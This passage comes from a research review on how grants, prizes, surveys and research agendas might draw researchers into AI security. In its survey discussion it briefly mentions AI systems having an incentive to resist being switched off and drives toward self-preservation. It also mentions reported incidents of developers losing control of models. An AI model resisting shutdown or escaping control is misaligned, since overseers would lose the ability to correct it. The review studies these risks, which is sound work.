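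The comparison also can't show how much the funding changed researchers' subjects, because people who apply to ARPA-E may have been turning towards clean energy anyway. Mancuso and Broström (2026) partly addressed this problem in *Do mission-oriented grant schemes shape the direction of science?* by including rejected applicants. They measured how closely the topics of researchers' papers resembled those of targeted calls from the Swedish Foundation for Strategic Research. They compared winners, rejected applicants and similar researchers in the same fields who had not applied.

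Applicants moved their research towards the call's topic more than non-applicants did. But rejected applicants moved at a similar rate to winners, and differences in how much the groups published afterwards could not explain this. Winning the money seems not to have changed the direction of applicants' research.

The call itself may have changed people's minds. Researchers learn from a call that an important body considers a topic worth studying, and calls often describe the open problems in some detail, much as a research agenda does. Writing a proposal prepares applicants further, because they have to read the literature, find collaborators and work out what they would do. Rejected applicants have therefore already done some of the work needed to switch subject and have a plan ready to use.

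If that is right, a funder gets more for its money than the number of grants suggests. Suppose that 50 researchers apply to a call, ten win $500,000 each, and all 50 move towards the topic. The $5 million has then shifted 50 people at $100,000 each, instead of ten at $500,000 each. But the chance of a grant persuaded the 50 to write proposals, and a list of questions without funding might have drawn hardly any of them. The Swedish result is therefore only limited evidence that publishing a research agenda would work on its own.

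Selection could also explain the result. Researchers who apply to a call on a topic were probably already planning to work on it, so both winners and losers would have moved towards it without the foundation's call. In that case, the call had almost no additional effect. Mancuso and Broström matched applicants to non-applicants, but they could match only on recorded characteristics, which don't include private plans to change direction. They acknowledge that they have not definitively separated the two explanations.

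Rejected applicants may also have found funding elsewhere. In the NIH system, an applicant who fails in a targeted call can revise the proposal and submit it to the open competition, and the agency's data don't link the two applications. If Swedish researchers did something similar, some of the rejected group were doing funded work on the same topic. The measured effect of the foundation's grant would then understate the effect of funding in general.

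A cleaner test would assign topics at random to receive a detailed call for research, the same call with a grant competition, or nothing. The difference between the first two groups would measure the effect of the money, and the third would show how many researchers were moving into the topics anyway. An AI security funder with a long list of questions could do this fairly cheaply, although it would need enough topics to average out chance differences between them.

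All of these studies except the count of applications measure a researcher's direction by her vocabulary or citations, and vocabulary can change while the research stays the same. *Science under Threat?* (2026) reports that when US government agencies began to avoid certain words in grant documents, economists at universities that rely heavily on federal money also used those words less, even in papers that acknowledged no federal funding. The study measured use of the words, not the number of papers on the subjects, so some economists may have kept their topic and renamed it.

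The same thing could happen in reverse, with a cryptographer adding "AI security" to the abstract of a proof she was writing anyway. Rejected applicants who hope to reapply have as much reason to do this as winners. But the economists also show that a funder's preferences can influence people who never receive its money, and the more hopeful reading of the Swedish study depends on this.

These measures also leave out the work that recruits abandon. The Sloan Foundation raised this possible loss when it described its grant for the research by Popp and a colleague.

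### Recognition prizes

A recognition prize rewards work already done, so it doesn't pay anyone to change subject. It might still attract people to a topic by showing that good work on it earns respect, but it could also deter them if they take the prize as a sign that the best work is finished. Prizewinners often move on to something else afterwards.

In *Scientific prizes and the extraordinary growth of scientific topics*, Jin, Ma and Uzzi (2021) compared the two possibilities using 405 prizes that scientists won 2,900 times between 1970 and 2007. They linked each prize to the topics on which the winner had published at least ten papers, giving 11,539 prizewinning topics in 19 disciplines.

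They then estimated how those topics would have grown without a prize. They matched each one with five topics in the same discipline that had won no prize but had followed the same path for the previous ten years. The topics had to match in every year on six measures: papers published, citations, the citations of the topic's leading scientists, the number of scientists who continued to work on it, the number of new entrants, and the number of star scientists, meaning the most cited 5% in the discipline. If a prizewinning topic later grew faster than its five matches, its past did not predict the extra growth.

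Ten years after the prize, the prizewinning topics were gaining 37% more new entrants than the matched topics and had 47% more star scientists. They also kept 55% more of the scientists who already worked on them. The gap opened in the first year and widened, averaging about 23% for entrants and 29% for stars over the decade. Almost half of the new entrants were young researchers publishing their first paper. However, only 60% of prizewinning topics outgrew their own five matches.

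Topics matched on their past may still have had different prospects. Suppose two topics have each attracted 100 new researchers a year for a decade, and one has just acquired a much better instrument. A prize committee of specialists will know about the instrument, and may well honour someone who works on that topic. The topic would then have grown faster even without the prize. The speed of the response makes this explanation more plausible, because many of the papers published in the year after a prize must have been under way before it. Jin and colleagues describe their own tests as non-causal, and leave open how prizes might produce growth.

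Movement between topics could also exaggerate the gap. If a prizewinning topic and a matched topic each have 100 researchers, and ten move from the matched topic to the prizewinning one, the prizewinning topic ends up 22% larger than the other (110 against 90), though it has grown by only 10% and the discipline has not grown at all. This is probably a minor problem for the estimate, because there are thousands of topics and few of the recruits are likely to have come from the five matched ones.

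Jin and colleagues found that increased NIH funding did not explain the growth of the 2,853 topics that had received NIH grants. Before the prize, those topics had about as much NIH funding as their matches, or slightly less, and the amount stayed level afterwards, but they still grew faster. Other funders might have increased their support, though the NIH is the dominant funder of medical research.

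Growth was greatest when the prize honoured recent work and belonged to a single discipline. Prizes that came with money were followed by slightly more growth than those without. A specialised prize for recent work would suit AI security, where nearly all the work is recent and such a prize would be easy to define. A prize also costs much less than a grant programme. But the prizes studied were all well known enough to be listed on Wikipedia, and a new one would start without their prestige. The topics also had at least one researcher with ten papers, and hardly anyone working on malicious uses of AI had that many in 2018. A recognition prize can help a field grow once it has some achievements to honour, but is of little use in starting one. Inducement prizes, which reward whoever solves a stated problem, don't have this limitation, but the study didn't cover them.

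### Where the studies agree and clash

The most consistent finding is that larger changes of subject are harder. Scientists rarely apply for funding for unfamiliar work, those who move far write fewer influential papers, and even students who change subject before their careers begin are at a slight disadvantage. These results come from different data and measures, so a flaw in any one of them is unlikely to explain the pattern. A funder with a fixed budget should therefore look for people whose present work is close to an AI security problem, and describe the problem in terms they already use. Where no such people exist, as with some of the policy questions, it should expect to pay for a long period of learning before it sees results. Myers remarked in 2019 that he knew of no grant meant simply to let scientists change their laboratory's focus, since funders almost always expect them to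 produce research at once.

The clearest disagreement is over whether winning a grant changes what people study. Myers found that it does, as did Popp and colleagues, while Mancuso and Broström found no significant difference between winners and losers. Myers has the best evidence on the effect of the money itself, because he compared people whose chances of winning differed for reasons unrelated to their plans. Mancuso and Broström's Swedish study also included people who never applied, which his comparison did not. Both findings could be right. If applying changes every applicant's research somewhat, and winning changes it a little more for a few years, a comparison of winners with losers will find a modest effect, and a less precise comparison may miss it.

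Myers reported in 2019 that the effects of targeted grants faded after four to five years, but his 2024 lecture slides say that scientists drawn into new topics by such grants tended to stay. Both might be true, because the effects are differences between winners and rejected applicants. If rejected applicants kept moving towards the topic, perhaps with money from elsewhere, the difference would shrink even if no winner left. The timing also fits winners returning to their old subjects when their grants ended, since the average NIH award in his data paid out over roughly five years. Following each group separately would show which explanation is right. This matters to funders because they would have to pay again for recruits who leave when the money ends.

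The studies also seem to disagree about how well outsiders do. Hill and colleagues found that large changes of subject usually lead to less influential papers. Yet Azoulay and colleagues found that when an eminent life scientist died, newcomers to the field wrote papers that were unusually likely to become highly cited. Those newcomers came largely from neighbouring fields, according to Myers's account of the work, so most of them probably did not move far. They also chose when to enter, just after an obstacle had disappeared, whereas many of the researchers who turned to COVID-19 were responding to an emergency. An outsider who has seen an opportunity close to her own work is a better prospect than one who comes from a distant field because the subject is suddenly urgent.

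Jin and colleagues show that prizewinning topics can grow quickly without extra NIH grants. They go too far in taking this as support for the view that money has little influence on what scientists study, because the grants hardly changed and the result can't show what a large increase would have done. The ARPA-E result suggests that money can shift people when the funder seeks out newcomers. Prizes and grants may also work on different people, with prizes mostly attracting those who could already take up the topic and grants covering the costs of those who could not.

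## What researchers and funders say in surveys and interviews

Surveys and interviews can reach both researchers who changed subject and those who considered it but stayed, while publication records and grant applications show only the first group. They are also the main evidence on awareness-raising, which recruits people only if they don't already know about a problem, take it seriously once they hear of it, and then change their work. Most of the studies asked about AI safety, especially alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue what its designers intend, so the answers are only indirect evidence about AI security.

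### What researchers already knew

Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford, emailed people who had submitted papers to major AI conferences and asked to interview them about the future of the field. The invitation didn't mention AI safety, so people already worried about it should not have been more likely to reply. But very few people replied, which Gates thought had biased the sample towards friendly people, who may also be more likely to agree with an interviewer.

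The 97 interviews took place in February and March 2022, before ChatGPT was released. About 76% of the interviewees had heard of AI safety and 41% had heard of AI alignment. They then heard two arguments for taking the risks seriously. The first was that very capable AI would pursue goals slightly different from those its designers intended, with dangerous results. Of the 95 people who responded, 55 accepted this argument at some point in the conversation. The second was that such systems would have an incentive to stop people from switching them off, and 55 of 91 people accepted it.

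*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey emailed to 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at the machine learning conference NeurIPS. The 111 who responded (about 10%) rated their familiarity with several ideas on a five-point scale from "Never heard of it" to "Know it well". A third had never heard of the alignment problem or had only heard of it. The same was true of 63% for instrumental convergence, the tendency of systems with different goals to seek the same means, such as staying switched on. The abstract says that only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, but 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well.

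These figures probably make researchers look less informed than they were. More than 40% of the same people had at most heard of empirical risk minimisation or Markov random fields, which are ordinary topics in machine learning courses. And 51% agreed that drives towards self-preservation and control would emerge in sufficiently advanced AI, which is much of what instrumental convergence means, so a researcher can evidently believe the idea without knowing its name.

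AI researchers seem to have been well aware of the dangers closest to AI security by late 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of people who had published at six leading AI venues, of whom 2,778 (15%) responded. About half of the respondents rated how much concern eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. Of these, 86% said the spread of false information deserved "substantial" or "extreme" concern, and 79% said the same of the manipulation of public opinion. Each of two other scenarios reached 73%: dangerous groups using AI to make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses, and authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations. Brundage and colleagues had warned of similar misuse in 2018.

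Seventeen of the people interviewed in 2022 also said they worried more about misuse than misalignment. Most AI researchers would therefore have learned little from a campaign telling them that their technology could be misused. They may still not have known much about narrower problems, such as the theft of model weights. The surveys don't cover lawyers or social scientists.

### Agreeing that somebody should do the work

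Most of the researchers in the 2023 survey also thought the work deserved more effort. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) gives the question as "How much should society prioritize AI safety research", compared with the present. Of the respondents, 36% answered "more" and 34% answered "much more". The survey's definition of safety research covered any AI-related work aimed mainly at reducing the risks of AI systems, which is broad enough to include much of AI security.

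Support was weaker when respondents compared alignment with other AI research. After reading a summary of the alignment problem, 54% called it very important or one of the most important problems in the field. But only 31% thought working on it today was more valuable than working on other problems in AI, and 30% thought it was less valuable. A researcher can consistently want society to spend more on a problem and still believe their own subject is at least as worthwhile. None of these questions covered whether respondents would work on the problem themselves.

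General statements of concern are even easier to agree with. In Field's survey, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. If the same people answered both questions, at least a fifth agreed with both statements.

Field suggests that much of the scepticism about AI safety comes from unfamiliarity with the research, which would be a good reason to raise awareness. People who knew more about instrumental convergence were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, so differences in familiarity account for about 5% of the variation in the answers. People who are already worried may also be more likely to read about the subject. The sample included about ten safety researchers, most of whom Field recruited through the fellowship that funded his study.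 They knew the terms and were much more worried than everyone else, and in a survey this small, ten such people are enough to affect the correlation.

### Changed opinions and changed work

Five or six months after the 2022 interviews, 86 of the interviewees received an email asking whether the conversation had a lasting effect on their beliefs and whether it had caused them to take new actions in their work. Of the 82 who replied, 42 (51%) reported a lasting effect on their beliefs and 12 (15%) reported new actions.

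The 15% figure for new actions is best taken as an upper limit on the share of interviewees whom the interviews moved towards safety research. "New actions" could mean anything from reading a paper to starting a project, and some people may have said yes out of politeness. There was also no comparison group to show how many would have done the same without the interview.

Among people who had accepted the alignment argument, 45% reported a lasting effect on their beliefs, compared with 60% of everyone else, so a lasting effect didn't necessarily mean that the arguments had persuaded someone. Perhaps the people who disagreed had found the discussion more surprising, or had heard the argument for the first time.

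Accepting the alignment argument was also a poor guide to whether somebody wanted to work on alignment. Of the fifty people who gave a view on both, about a third were interested in doing the work or already doing it, including 32% of those who accepted the argument and 31% of those who didn't. This comparison is imperfect, because the interviewer tended not to ask sceptics whether they would work on the problem, and the sceptics who were asked may have been unusually open to it.

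Thirteen people said that they might work on alignment, but none of the 11 whose follow-up answers are known reported doing anything new. Among those classed as not interested, 7 of 28 reported doing something new. If interest made no difference, a gap this large in that direction would arise about 8% of the time, so it may be a coincidence. It may also reflect how the answers were classified, because the "not interested" group included people who already worked on the safety of current systems and could easily have added to that work.

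The reasons people gave are more useful than the counts. Almost all of the 13 said they would first need to learn more, or would need a more specific research question or some incentive. Those who weren't interested often said they had other priorities and skills, or would want to see examples of the problem in existing systems. In the decision model, these are switching costs and career rewards, which a talk about the importance of the problem does little to change. A list of questions suited to their skills might do more, and AI security at least has plenty of examples from existing systems.

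To test persuasion more directly, Field gave each respondent one of four short texts at random and asked how much they agreed with nine statements before and after reading it. Three of the texts warned about the dangers of advanced technology. They were by the computer scientist Bill Joy, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, and Stuart Russell, the co-author of a leading AI textbook. The fourth, intended as a neutral baseline, was a Wired article about a technique for blocking the malicious use of AI.

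Readers became slightly more concerned on average, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance, and the four texts had similar effects. Only 87 people reached this part of the survey, about 22 for each text, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. The experiment is also an odd test of awareness-raising about AI security, because the article meant to be neutral was the closest to that subject.

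The interviews may have had more effect than the text excerpts, which took less than five minutes to read, because an interviewer can answer a person's own objections. But the two studies also measured change differently. The interviewees judged for themselves whether their beliefs had changed, while Field compared answers to the same questions, which is a stricter test. He did not ask whether anyone's work changed afterwards.

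### Whether events do more than argument

Between the surveys of conference authors in 2022 and 2023, OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4, and many prominent people signed two public letters about the dangers of AI. In 2022, researchers' combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2060. A year later that date was 2047, 13 years earlier, although it had moved by only one year between 2016 and 2022. Yet Grace and colleagues found that the share of researchers who wanted society to give safety research a higher priority had risen only slightly since 2022.

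The number of safety papers at the main machine learning conferences then more than tripled in 2024, although researchers' stated priorities had hardly changed. Most researchers already favoured more safety research, so changed priorities can explain little of the increase. More likely, capable language models gave them something to experiment on, and the sudden interest gave them colleagues, reviewers and potential employers. In the decision model's terms, the events of that year may have lowered c and raised R_new more than they raised v.

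That would fit what the people interviewed in 2022 said they were missing. But the two letters were arguments as well as events, and their effect can't be separated from the effect of the new models. The COVID-19 pandemic is a clearer case of an event changing what scientists study, although it also brought emergency funding.

According to the Paris Peace Forum's *Unlocking Public-Interest Research on Cyber-Capable AI* (2026), Anthropic's model Claude Mythos found more than a thousand serious vulnerabilities in widely used software in under a month. In May 2026, more than a hundred researchers from 13 countries met in Singapore and revised a shared list of research priorities. They moved the misuse of AI for cyberattacks to the top of the risks they presented to policymakers, ahead of biosecurity and child safety, because models' cyberattack abilities had increased abruptly.

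This shows that events can change a research agenda within months, but not that the people in Singapore, or anyone who read their list, began to work on something else. Changing subject can take longer than revising a list at a meeting, because researchers may have to finish old grants, hire people and learn new methods.

The Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, surveyed national security leaders before several incidents in which developers lost control of advanced models. In the institute's announcement, *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, lead author Mariami Tkeshelashvili was sure that the incidents would have influenced the results. This is only a conjecture, though a plausible one, and it concerns the opinions of officials rather than the work of researchers. A better test would compare what the same researchers proposed and published before and after the incidents, and check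 whether the change was greater than in similar subjects that had no such incidents.

### Researchers and funders on AI-enabled cyber threats

The Paris Peace Forum, which runs an annual conference on international problems, and the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA (CeSIA), a French AI safety organisation, jointly consulted researchers and funders in ten countries. They started with a round table in Paris in February 2026 and published the results in July. The researchers came from AI safety and security and from traditional cybersecurity. The two organisations asked what prevented them from doing substantial work where these areas meet.

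They described five obstacles:

- **Threat models.** Cybersecurity specialists reason from recorded incidents, while AI specialists try to anticipate abilities that no model has shown yet. They have no shared baseline for judging how much AI would help an attacker.
- **Reproducible evaluation.** Most tests use stylised exercises that models soon master, and there is no agreed standard of evidence, so one team's results are hard for another to check.
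- **Access.** Most independent researchers depend on developers for access to the most capable models and to data on how they behave, and developers can withdraw it.
- **Computing.** Models do better on cyber tasks when the tester can spend more on computing, so a researcher with a small budget will underestimate what an attacker could do.
- **Careers.** The work requires both machine learning and practical security skills. People with both can earn more at large AI companies, while funders and journals reward those who stay within one discipline.

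Lack of awareness isn't among these obstacles, but the consultation couldn't have revealed much of it, because people who have never heard of a subject don't take part in consultations about it. The answers show what hinders researchers who are already interested, which is useful for a funder who wants to keep them or help them do more. They are less useful for working out how to reach a cryptographer who has never considered AI security.

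Some respondents thought the field already had enough good research questions. An independent researcher in Switzerland said, "We already broadly know what we need to study", and asked instead for shared infrastructure that would make studies reproducible and safe. Detailed lists of research areas do exist, including the one in IAPS's *Expert Survey*, in which 53 specialists rated parts of a list of 105 areas.

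The Paris Peace Forum concludes that the main constraint is the "architecture of allocation", meaning how funders divide and distribute money, more than a shortage of it. Researchers said that calls for proposals tended to be about either AI or cybersecurity. Reviewers judged proposals by criteria that didn't fit the problem, or found them too applied for research grants but not developed enough for implementation funding. Some researchers had therefore designed their programmes around the available funding instead of the gaps they thought most serious. This at least suggests that funders influence which topics people already in the field choose, which supports the more hopeful reading of the Swedish study of targeted calls.

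The method is too weak to establish the larger conclusion. The Paris Peace Forum doesn't report how many people took part, how it chose them or how many held each view, and it quotes participants anonymously. Both groups also had reasons to favour the conclusion. Rejected applicants may prefer to blame the reviewers, and funders may find it easier to admit to awkward procedures than to small budgets. The organisers also want to coordinate funders through a joint roadmap, which would be most useful if poor coordination were the problem.

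Some of the evidence suggests that money is scarce. Computing time and salaries that can compete with those of AI companies both cost money. The Paris Peace Forum also says that for every $400 invested in advancing AI, about $1 of philanthropic money goes to AI safety and security research, and that almost none of this reaches work on cyber threats. That ratio suggests a shortage of money more than a problem with how it is distributed, but it doesn't match the figures in the Forum's own note, which are hundreds of billions of dollars a year for AI development and about $200 million for the philanthropic research. Even $200 billion for development would make the ratio 1,000 to 1. The comparison also leaves out public funding and companies' own safety research, so it can't show how much the field receives in total.

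A funder could distinguish bad routing from scarcity by comparing proposals that reviewers rated equally good. Suppose 100 of these proposals are within a single field and 100 combine AI with cybersecurity. If the funder pays for 30 of the single-field proposals and 10 of the combined ones, the combined proposals are losing out because of how the money is divided. If it pays for 10 of each, there is too little money. The white paper cites a 2016 study by Bromham and colleagues in *Nature*, which found that interdisciplinary proposals consistently had less success. This makes it credible that bad routing is part of the problem, but it doesn't rule out scarcity.

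The complaint about the speed of funding is easier to check. A representative of an American philanthropic organisation said that it takes about five months, at best, to go from a call for proposals to payment. The UK AI Security Institute estimated in early 2026 that the length of the cyber tasks models could complete unaided was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, it would slightly more than double in five months. A study of what current models can do could therefore be out of date before it began, although the delay would matter less for research on more lasting questions, such as how to secure model weights.

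### More money or more years

Funders can also change the size and length of their grants. In *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, Myers and Tham (2023) asked professors at about 150 American universities what they would do with an unexpected grant for any research they liked. They sent the survey to 131,672 people between October 2022 and March 2023, and only 3.3% completed it. The final sample was 4,175 professors who did research, in subjects from engineering to history.

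Each professor considered one hypothetical grant with a randomly chosen amount ($100,000 to $2 million) and length (two to ten years). They then picked the two most important changes it would allow them to make, from a list of five. Expanding current projects was the most common choice (61%), followed by taking more risks (53%), working faster (36%), pursuing projects less related to their current work (33%) and making their results more accurate or reliable (17%).

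Larger grants did not make professors more inclined to change direction. The estimates imply that raising the grant from $100,000 to $2 million would increase the share who chose to expand current projects by about 8 percentage points and reduce the share who chose work less related to their current research by about 5. The reduction could be due to chance, given the number of comparisons. Because everyone had to pick exactly two changes, it might also mean only that new directions became less important than expansion, and a professor with $2 million could still start more new projects than one with $100,000.

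Longer grants had almost no effect on whether professors chose new research directions. They made professors less concerned with speed and those with tenure more willing to take risks, probably because their jobs didn't depend on quick results. On average, professors would give up only about $50,000 to extend a grant by a year, when the typical grant on offer was worth nearly $800,000. A funder can't expect to attract many recruits by offering a longer grant instead of a larger one.

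These answers suggest that funders who want researchers to take up AI security should ask for it specifically, because most researchers given a larger unrestricted grant would do more of what they already do. But some evidence from real grants suggests otherwise. Myers and Tham describe an earlier comparison of leading biomedical scientists, in which those funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute were more likely to change direction than those funded by the NIH. The institute's grants are larger, longer and less restrictive, but it may also choose more adventurous people.

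Myers and Tham similarly think, based on their own results, that a grant's design affects who applies more than it affects what the winners do. This is consistent with the Swedish finding that winners and rejected applicants moved towards a call's topic at similar rates. If they are right, a funder has the most influence when deciding what to offer and whom to tell about it.

### From intentions to behaviour

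Hypothetical questions are useful where real examples are rare. Hardly any American research grants last more than six years, so nobody could learn much about ten-year grants from existing records. People can also report obstacles that publications don't show, such as when they never proposed a project because they expected reviewers to dislike it. Their reasons for staying in their current field are probably more reliable than their predictions of what they would do without those obstacles, since they have only worked with the obstacles in place.

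The exact figures from surveys deserve less trust, because they can depend heavily on how a question is worded. Grace and colleagues asked some researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and asked others the same about every occupation. The combined forecasts were 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations, a gap of 69 years, although the two questions mean nearly the same thing. A small difference between two surveys on whether people would work on AI security therefore means very little.

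Low response rates leave further room for error. In the 2023 survey, 15% of the people invited responded, and 70% of those asked wanted more priority for safety research. If nothing were known about the other 85%, the true figure for everyone invited could be anywhere from 10.5% to 95.5%, but the real uncertainty is much smaller. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Katja Grace notes that the invitation didn't mention risk and that about 95% of those who started the survey reached the end. People who had hardly thought about the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median chance of human extinction or a similar disaster, 5%, as the whole sample. These checks make a large bias in the extinction estimates unlikely, though they are less direct evidence about research priorities.

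Established researchers, a particular target of the 2018 proposal, are harder to survey. AI Impacts found that authors with more than 1,000 citations were only 69% as likely to take part as authors in general. Seniority made little difference to their views on extreme risks, but it could make them much less willing to change fields, since they have more to lose.

An experiment could measure how awareness-raising affects what researchers work on without relying on self-reports. A funder could send a good explanation of an AI security problem to a random selection of conference authors, then compare their later papers with those of authors who received nothing. If 5% of authors would publish on the problem within three years anyway, and the explanation raised this to 7%, about 2,200 authors in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The organisers of the 2023 survey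 had working email addresses for more than 18,000 authors. Because papers are public, the results would not depend on who chose to reply.

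## How research agendas on AI and security have been written and used

Most of the AI researchers who told Vael Gates in 2022 that they might work on alignment wanted to learn more first, or wanted a more specific question or some incentive. A research agenda can supply the question, and it can show a funder what to pay for. How well it does these things depends partly on who chose the questions. For AI and security, small groups wrote some of the agendas, experts scored others item by item, and participants at large meetings agreed on the rest.

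### Small groups of authors

Brundage and colleagues put most of their questions in an appendix, which they called a "jumping-off point" for researchers. It covers 16 topics, from rewards for people who report flaws in AI systems to ways of tracking the world's computing hardware. Some questions are very broad, such as what AI can learn from the control of nuclear technology and cryptography, while others would fit in a single paper, such as whether anyone who tracks computing hardware should include video game consoles. The appendix doesn't rank its topics by importance, although participants in the 2017 workshop had voted on countermeasures.

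Buchanan's *A National Security Research Agenda for Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* has a narrower subject. He wrote it for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, and addressed it to national security policymakers and to scholars who would otherwise overlook the technology. The agenda is policy-oriented, meaning that he picked questions whose answers would inform decisions by governments, companies or research bodies. He left out purely technical questions because other people had already specified many of them well and were making promising progress. His questions concern how machine learning might change cyberattacks, how it might help defenders, where machine learning systems are vulnerable, and how all of this might affect relations between states.

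Neither document invited funding applications. A small group can write an agenda quickly and include questions that no specialist has taken up yet, which is useful in a new subject. But readers have to trust the group's judgement, because nobody else has scored or challenged its choices.

### Scores from experts

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) wanted to tell funders which technical research would reduce risk most for the money. It listed 105 research areas and invited 515 researchers to score them between December 2024 and March 2025, starting with the first author of each paper it had used as an example of an area. The 53 who responded picked the categories they knew about and rated how strongly they agreed with two statements about areas within them, from 1 ("Strongly Disagree") to 5 ("Strongly Agree").

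The importance statement was that solving an area's main problems and putting the solutions into practice would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, defined as more than 100 deaths or more than $10 billion of economic damage. The tractability statement was that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. IAPS multiplied the two averages to get a "promise" score, with a maximum of 25 (5 × 5).

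Cyber-capability evaluations, which test how much a model could contribute to cyberattacks, ranked fifth. Four people scored the area, giving it an average of 4.5 for importance and 4.25 for tractability, which multiply to a promise score of 19.13. If one person had given it a 3 for importance instead of a 5, its promise score would have been 17, tied with the area in fifteenth place. In eight of the top 15 areas, only three or four people scored importance, so the areas' exact order means little.

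Multiplying the scores also favours areas that do fairly well on both. An area with two 4s gets 16, while one with a 5 and a 3 gets 15. This put work on protecting AI systems at a disadvantage. Access control and interface hardening, which limits who can use a model and how, scored 4.75 for importance, more than cyber-capability evaluations. But it scored 2.75 for tractability, so its promise score was only 13.06. Six of the ten largest gaps between importance and tractability were in cybersecurity or infrastructure security. The experts doubted that $10 million and two years would be enough for such work, but a funder who read only the top 15 might conclude that they consider it a low priority. IAPS listed these areas separately and recommended larger, longer programmes for them.

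IAPS found it encouraging that 52 of the 53 respondents gave at least one area 4 or more on both scales. This result is weaker evidence than it seems, because respondents scored the subjects they knew best, and few researchers think their own subject is unimportant or that another $10 million would achieve nothing.

Gekker and colleagues, who worked mainly at RAND and the security company Irregular, also relied on expert scores. They interviewed five experts and drew up a list of 60 possible projects. At a workshop, seven people from industry, four from government and three from civil society added to the list and scored each project's importance. Seven other experts then estimated how much effort each would take, and researchers searched public sources for work already under way. The team combined the results as follows:

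cost-effectiveness = average importance ÷ (average effort × (existing efforts + 1))

The last term roughly adjusts for additionality. If three groups are already working on a project, a fourth gets a quarter of the value. A project with an importance of 40 and an effort of 4 scores 10 if nobody is working on it, but 2.5 if three groups are. The formula counts a small team and a large company equally, and it can't include work that companies and governments keep secret.

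The importance scores need similar care. Participants rated projects from 1 to 5, but Gekker and colleagues converted those ratings to −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100 to match the descriptions in their scoring guide. A 5 therefore counts ten times as much as a 4. With 14 participants, one person changing a 4 to a 5 would raise a project's average by at least 6.4 points (90 ÷ 14). The top ten projects scored between 35.2 and 46.9, so two such changes could have moved the tenth project to first place.

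The differences in cost-effectiveness are much larger. A public collection of AI security tools and training materials ranked first for cost-effectiveness at 2.29, although it scored only 8.75 for importance. A national strategy for deterring other countries from stealing or sabotaging AI ranked first for importance but scored 0.18 for cost-effectiveness. Irregular's *Introducing AI Security Priorities* (2026), a short summary of the work, likewise contrasts inexpensive shared resources with important projects that need governments, large institutions or deep technical research.

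That contrast is useful to different readers, since a small team could build the collection but only a government could adopt the deterrence strategy. But several of the 18 areas in the final agenda, such as background checks for employees of AI companies, are mostly jobs for institutions, so the agenda would give our cryptographer less to work on than one might expect from 18 areas. Both teams wrote partly for funders, but neither set of scores came with funding.

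### Agreement at meetings

More than 100 people from 11 countries discussed a shared agenda for AI safety research in Singapore in April 2025. According to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), an eight-member committee, including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, had drafted it from the *International AI Safety Report* and more than a dozen earlier lists of priorities. Participants commented in writing and in person, and the committee revised the draft several times, looking for points of broad agreement.

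The participants came from rival companies and countries, which gives the result unusual authority. They could agree partly because some safety research gives nobody much competitive advantage. The document compares this to Boeing and Airbus, which compete to sell aircraft but share information about safety. The need for agreement makes it easy to leave out questions that are disputed or that only a few people understand. The agenda also excludes policy research, so it offers little to the lawyers and social scientists whom the 2018 proposal would have needed.

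*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) updated the agenda after another meeting that May. Its contributors added a separate fourth part on preparing society for AI failures and misuse, because a growing number of incidents had shown that prevention was not enough. They also sorted the technical priorities into subjects that policymakers would recognise. They judged the science comparatively mature in one of these subjects, child safety and image-based abuse, and said the main constraint there was getting people to adopt common standards and safeguards that users can't easily remove. Recruiting more researchers would do less good in that subject than in one where nobody knows what works.

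The contributors hope to inform research funding, but neither version came with a fund. Repeating the exercise each year at least keeps the agenda current. The 2018 report had no arrangement for yearly updates. IAPS acknowledged that new problems had emerged within months of its survey, after companies released models that reason at length before answering.

Funders were more closely involved in *Securing AI Systems*, a two-day meeting in Washington and online in April 2026. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, held it at the request of the NSF. Ellen Zegura, who is responsible for the NSF's AI funding strategy, gave opening remarks. Staff from the NSF and DARPA led two of the discussions, and Kathleen Fisher, the head of the British research-funding agency ARIA, also spoke. After panels on topics such as threat models, AI agents and evaluation, the organisers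 set aside 50 minutes for participants to identify priorities.

The NSF didn't promise any money, but its staff could hear the arguments before deciding what to fund. A researcher might expect some of the topics to become calls for proposals, which would raise the expected value of an award in the decision model. Schmidt Sciences' *Achieving a Secure AI Agent Ecosystem* (2025) came from a similar meeting that the philanthropic funder held with RAND and the security company Palo Alto Networks. The Alignment Project, an international fund led by the UK AI Security Institute, goes further by publishing its priority areas alongside an offer of grants.

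The National Academies also planned an issue paper, *Toward a Research Agenda for Securing Artificial Intelligence*, to develop the discussion. The paper was to focus on protecting AI systems and give less attention to the use of AI in cyberattacks, so its subject was much narrower than the one Brundage and colleagues surveyed.

### What makes a question usable

A qualified outsider can start work on a question most easily if she has a defined problem, data she can obtain, a method she knows or can learn, somewhere to publish and somebody who would use the answer. Without these, she has to do a lot of unpaid work before she can write a proposal. An agenda makes it easier for her to switch fields by supplying them, but mostly raises awareness if it only names an important subject.

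In their appendix, Brundage and colleagues ask whether data poisoning and adversarial examples carry the same legal penalties as traditional hacking, and whether they should. Buchanan suggests that machine learning could speed up cyber operations, which would force officials to decide quickly on incomplete information and might make them more likely to misinterpret what they see. Both are policy questions, but the legal one is much easier to start researching.

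| What the researcher needs | Legal penalties for attacks on AI | Speed and misinterpretation in cyber operations |
|---|---|---|
| A defined problem | Yes, once she chooses a country and a type of attack | Not until she decides how to measure misinterpretation |
| Data | Laws and court rulings are public | Governments keep many real cases secret |
| A method | Ordinary legal analysis | Simulated crises, which she would have to design |
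| A place to publish | Law reviews | Journals of international security |
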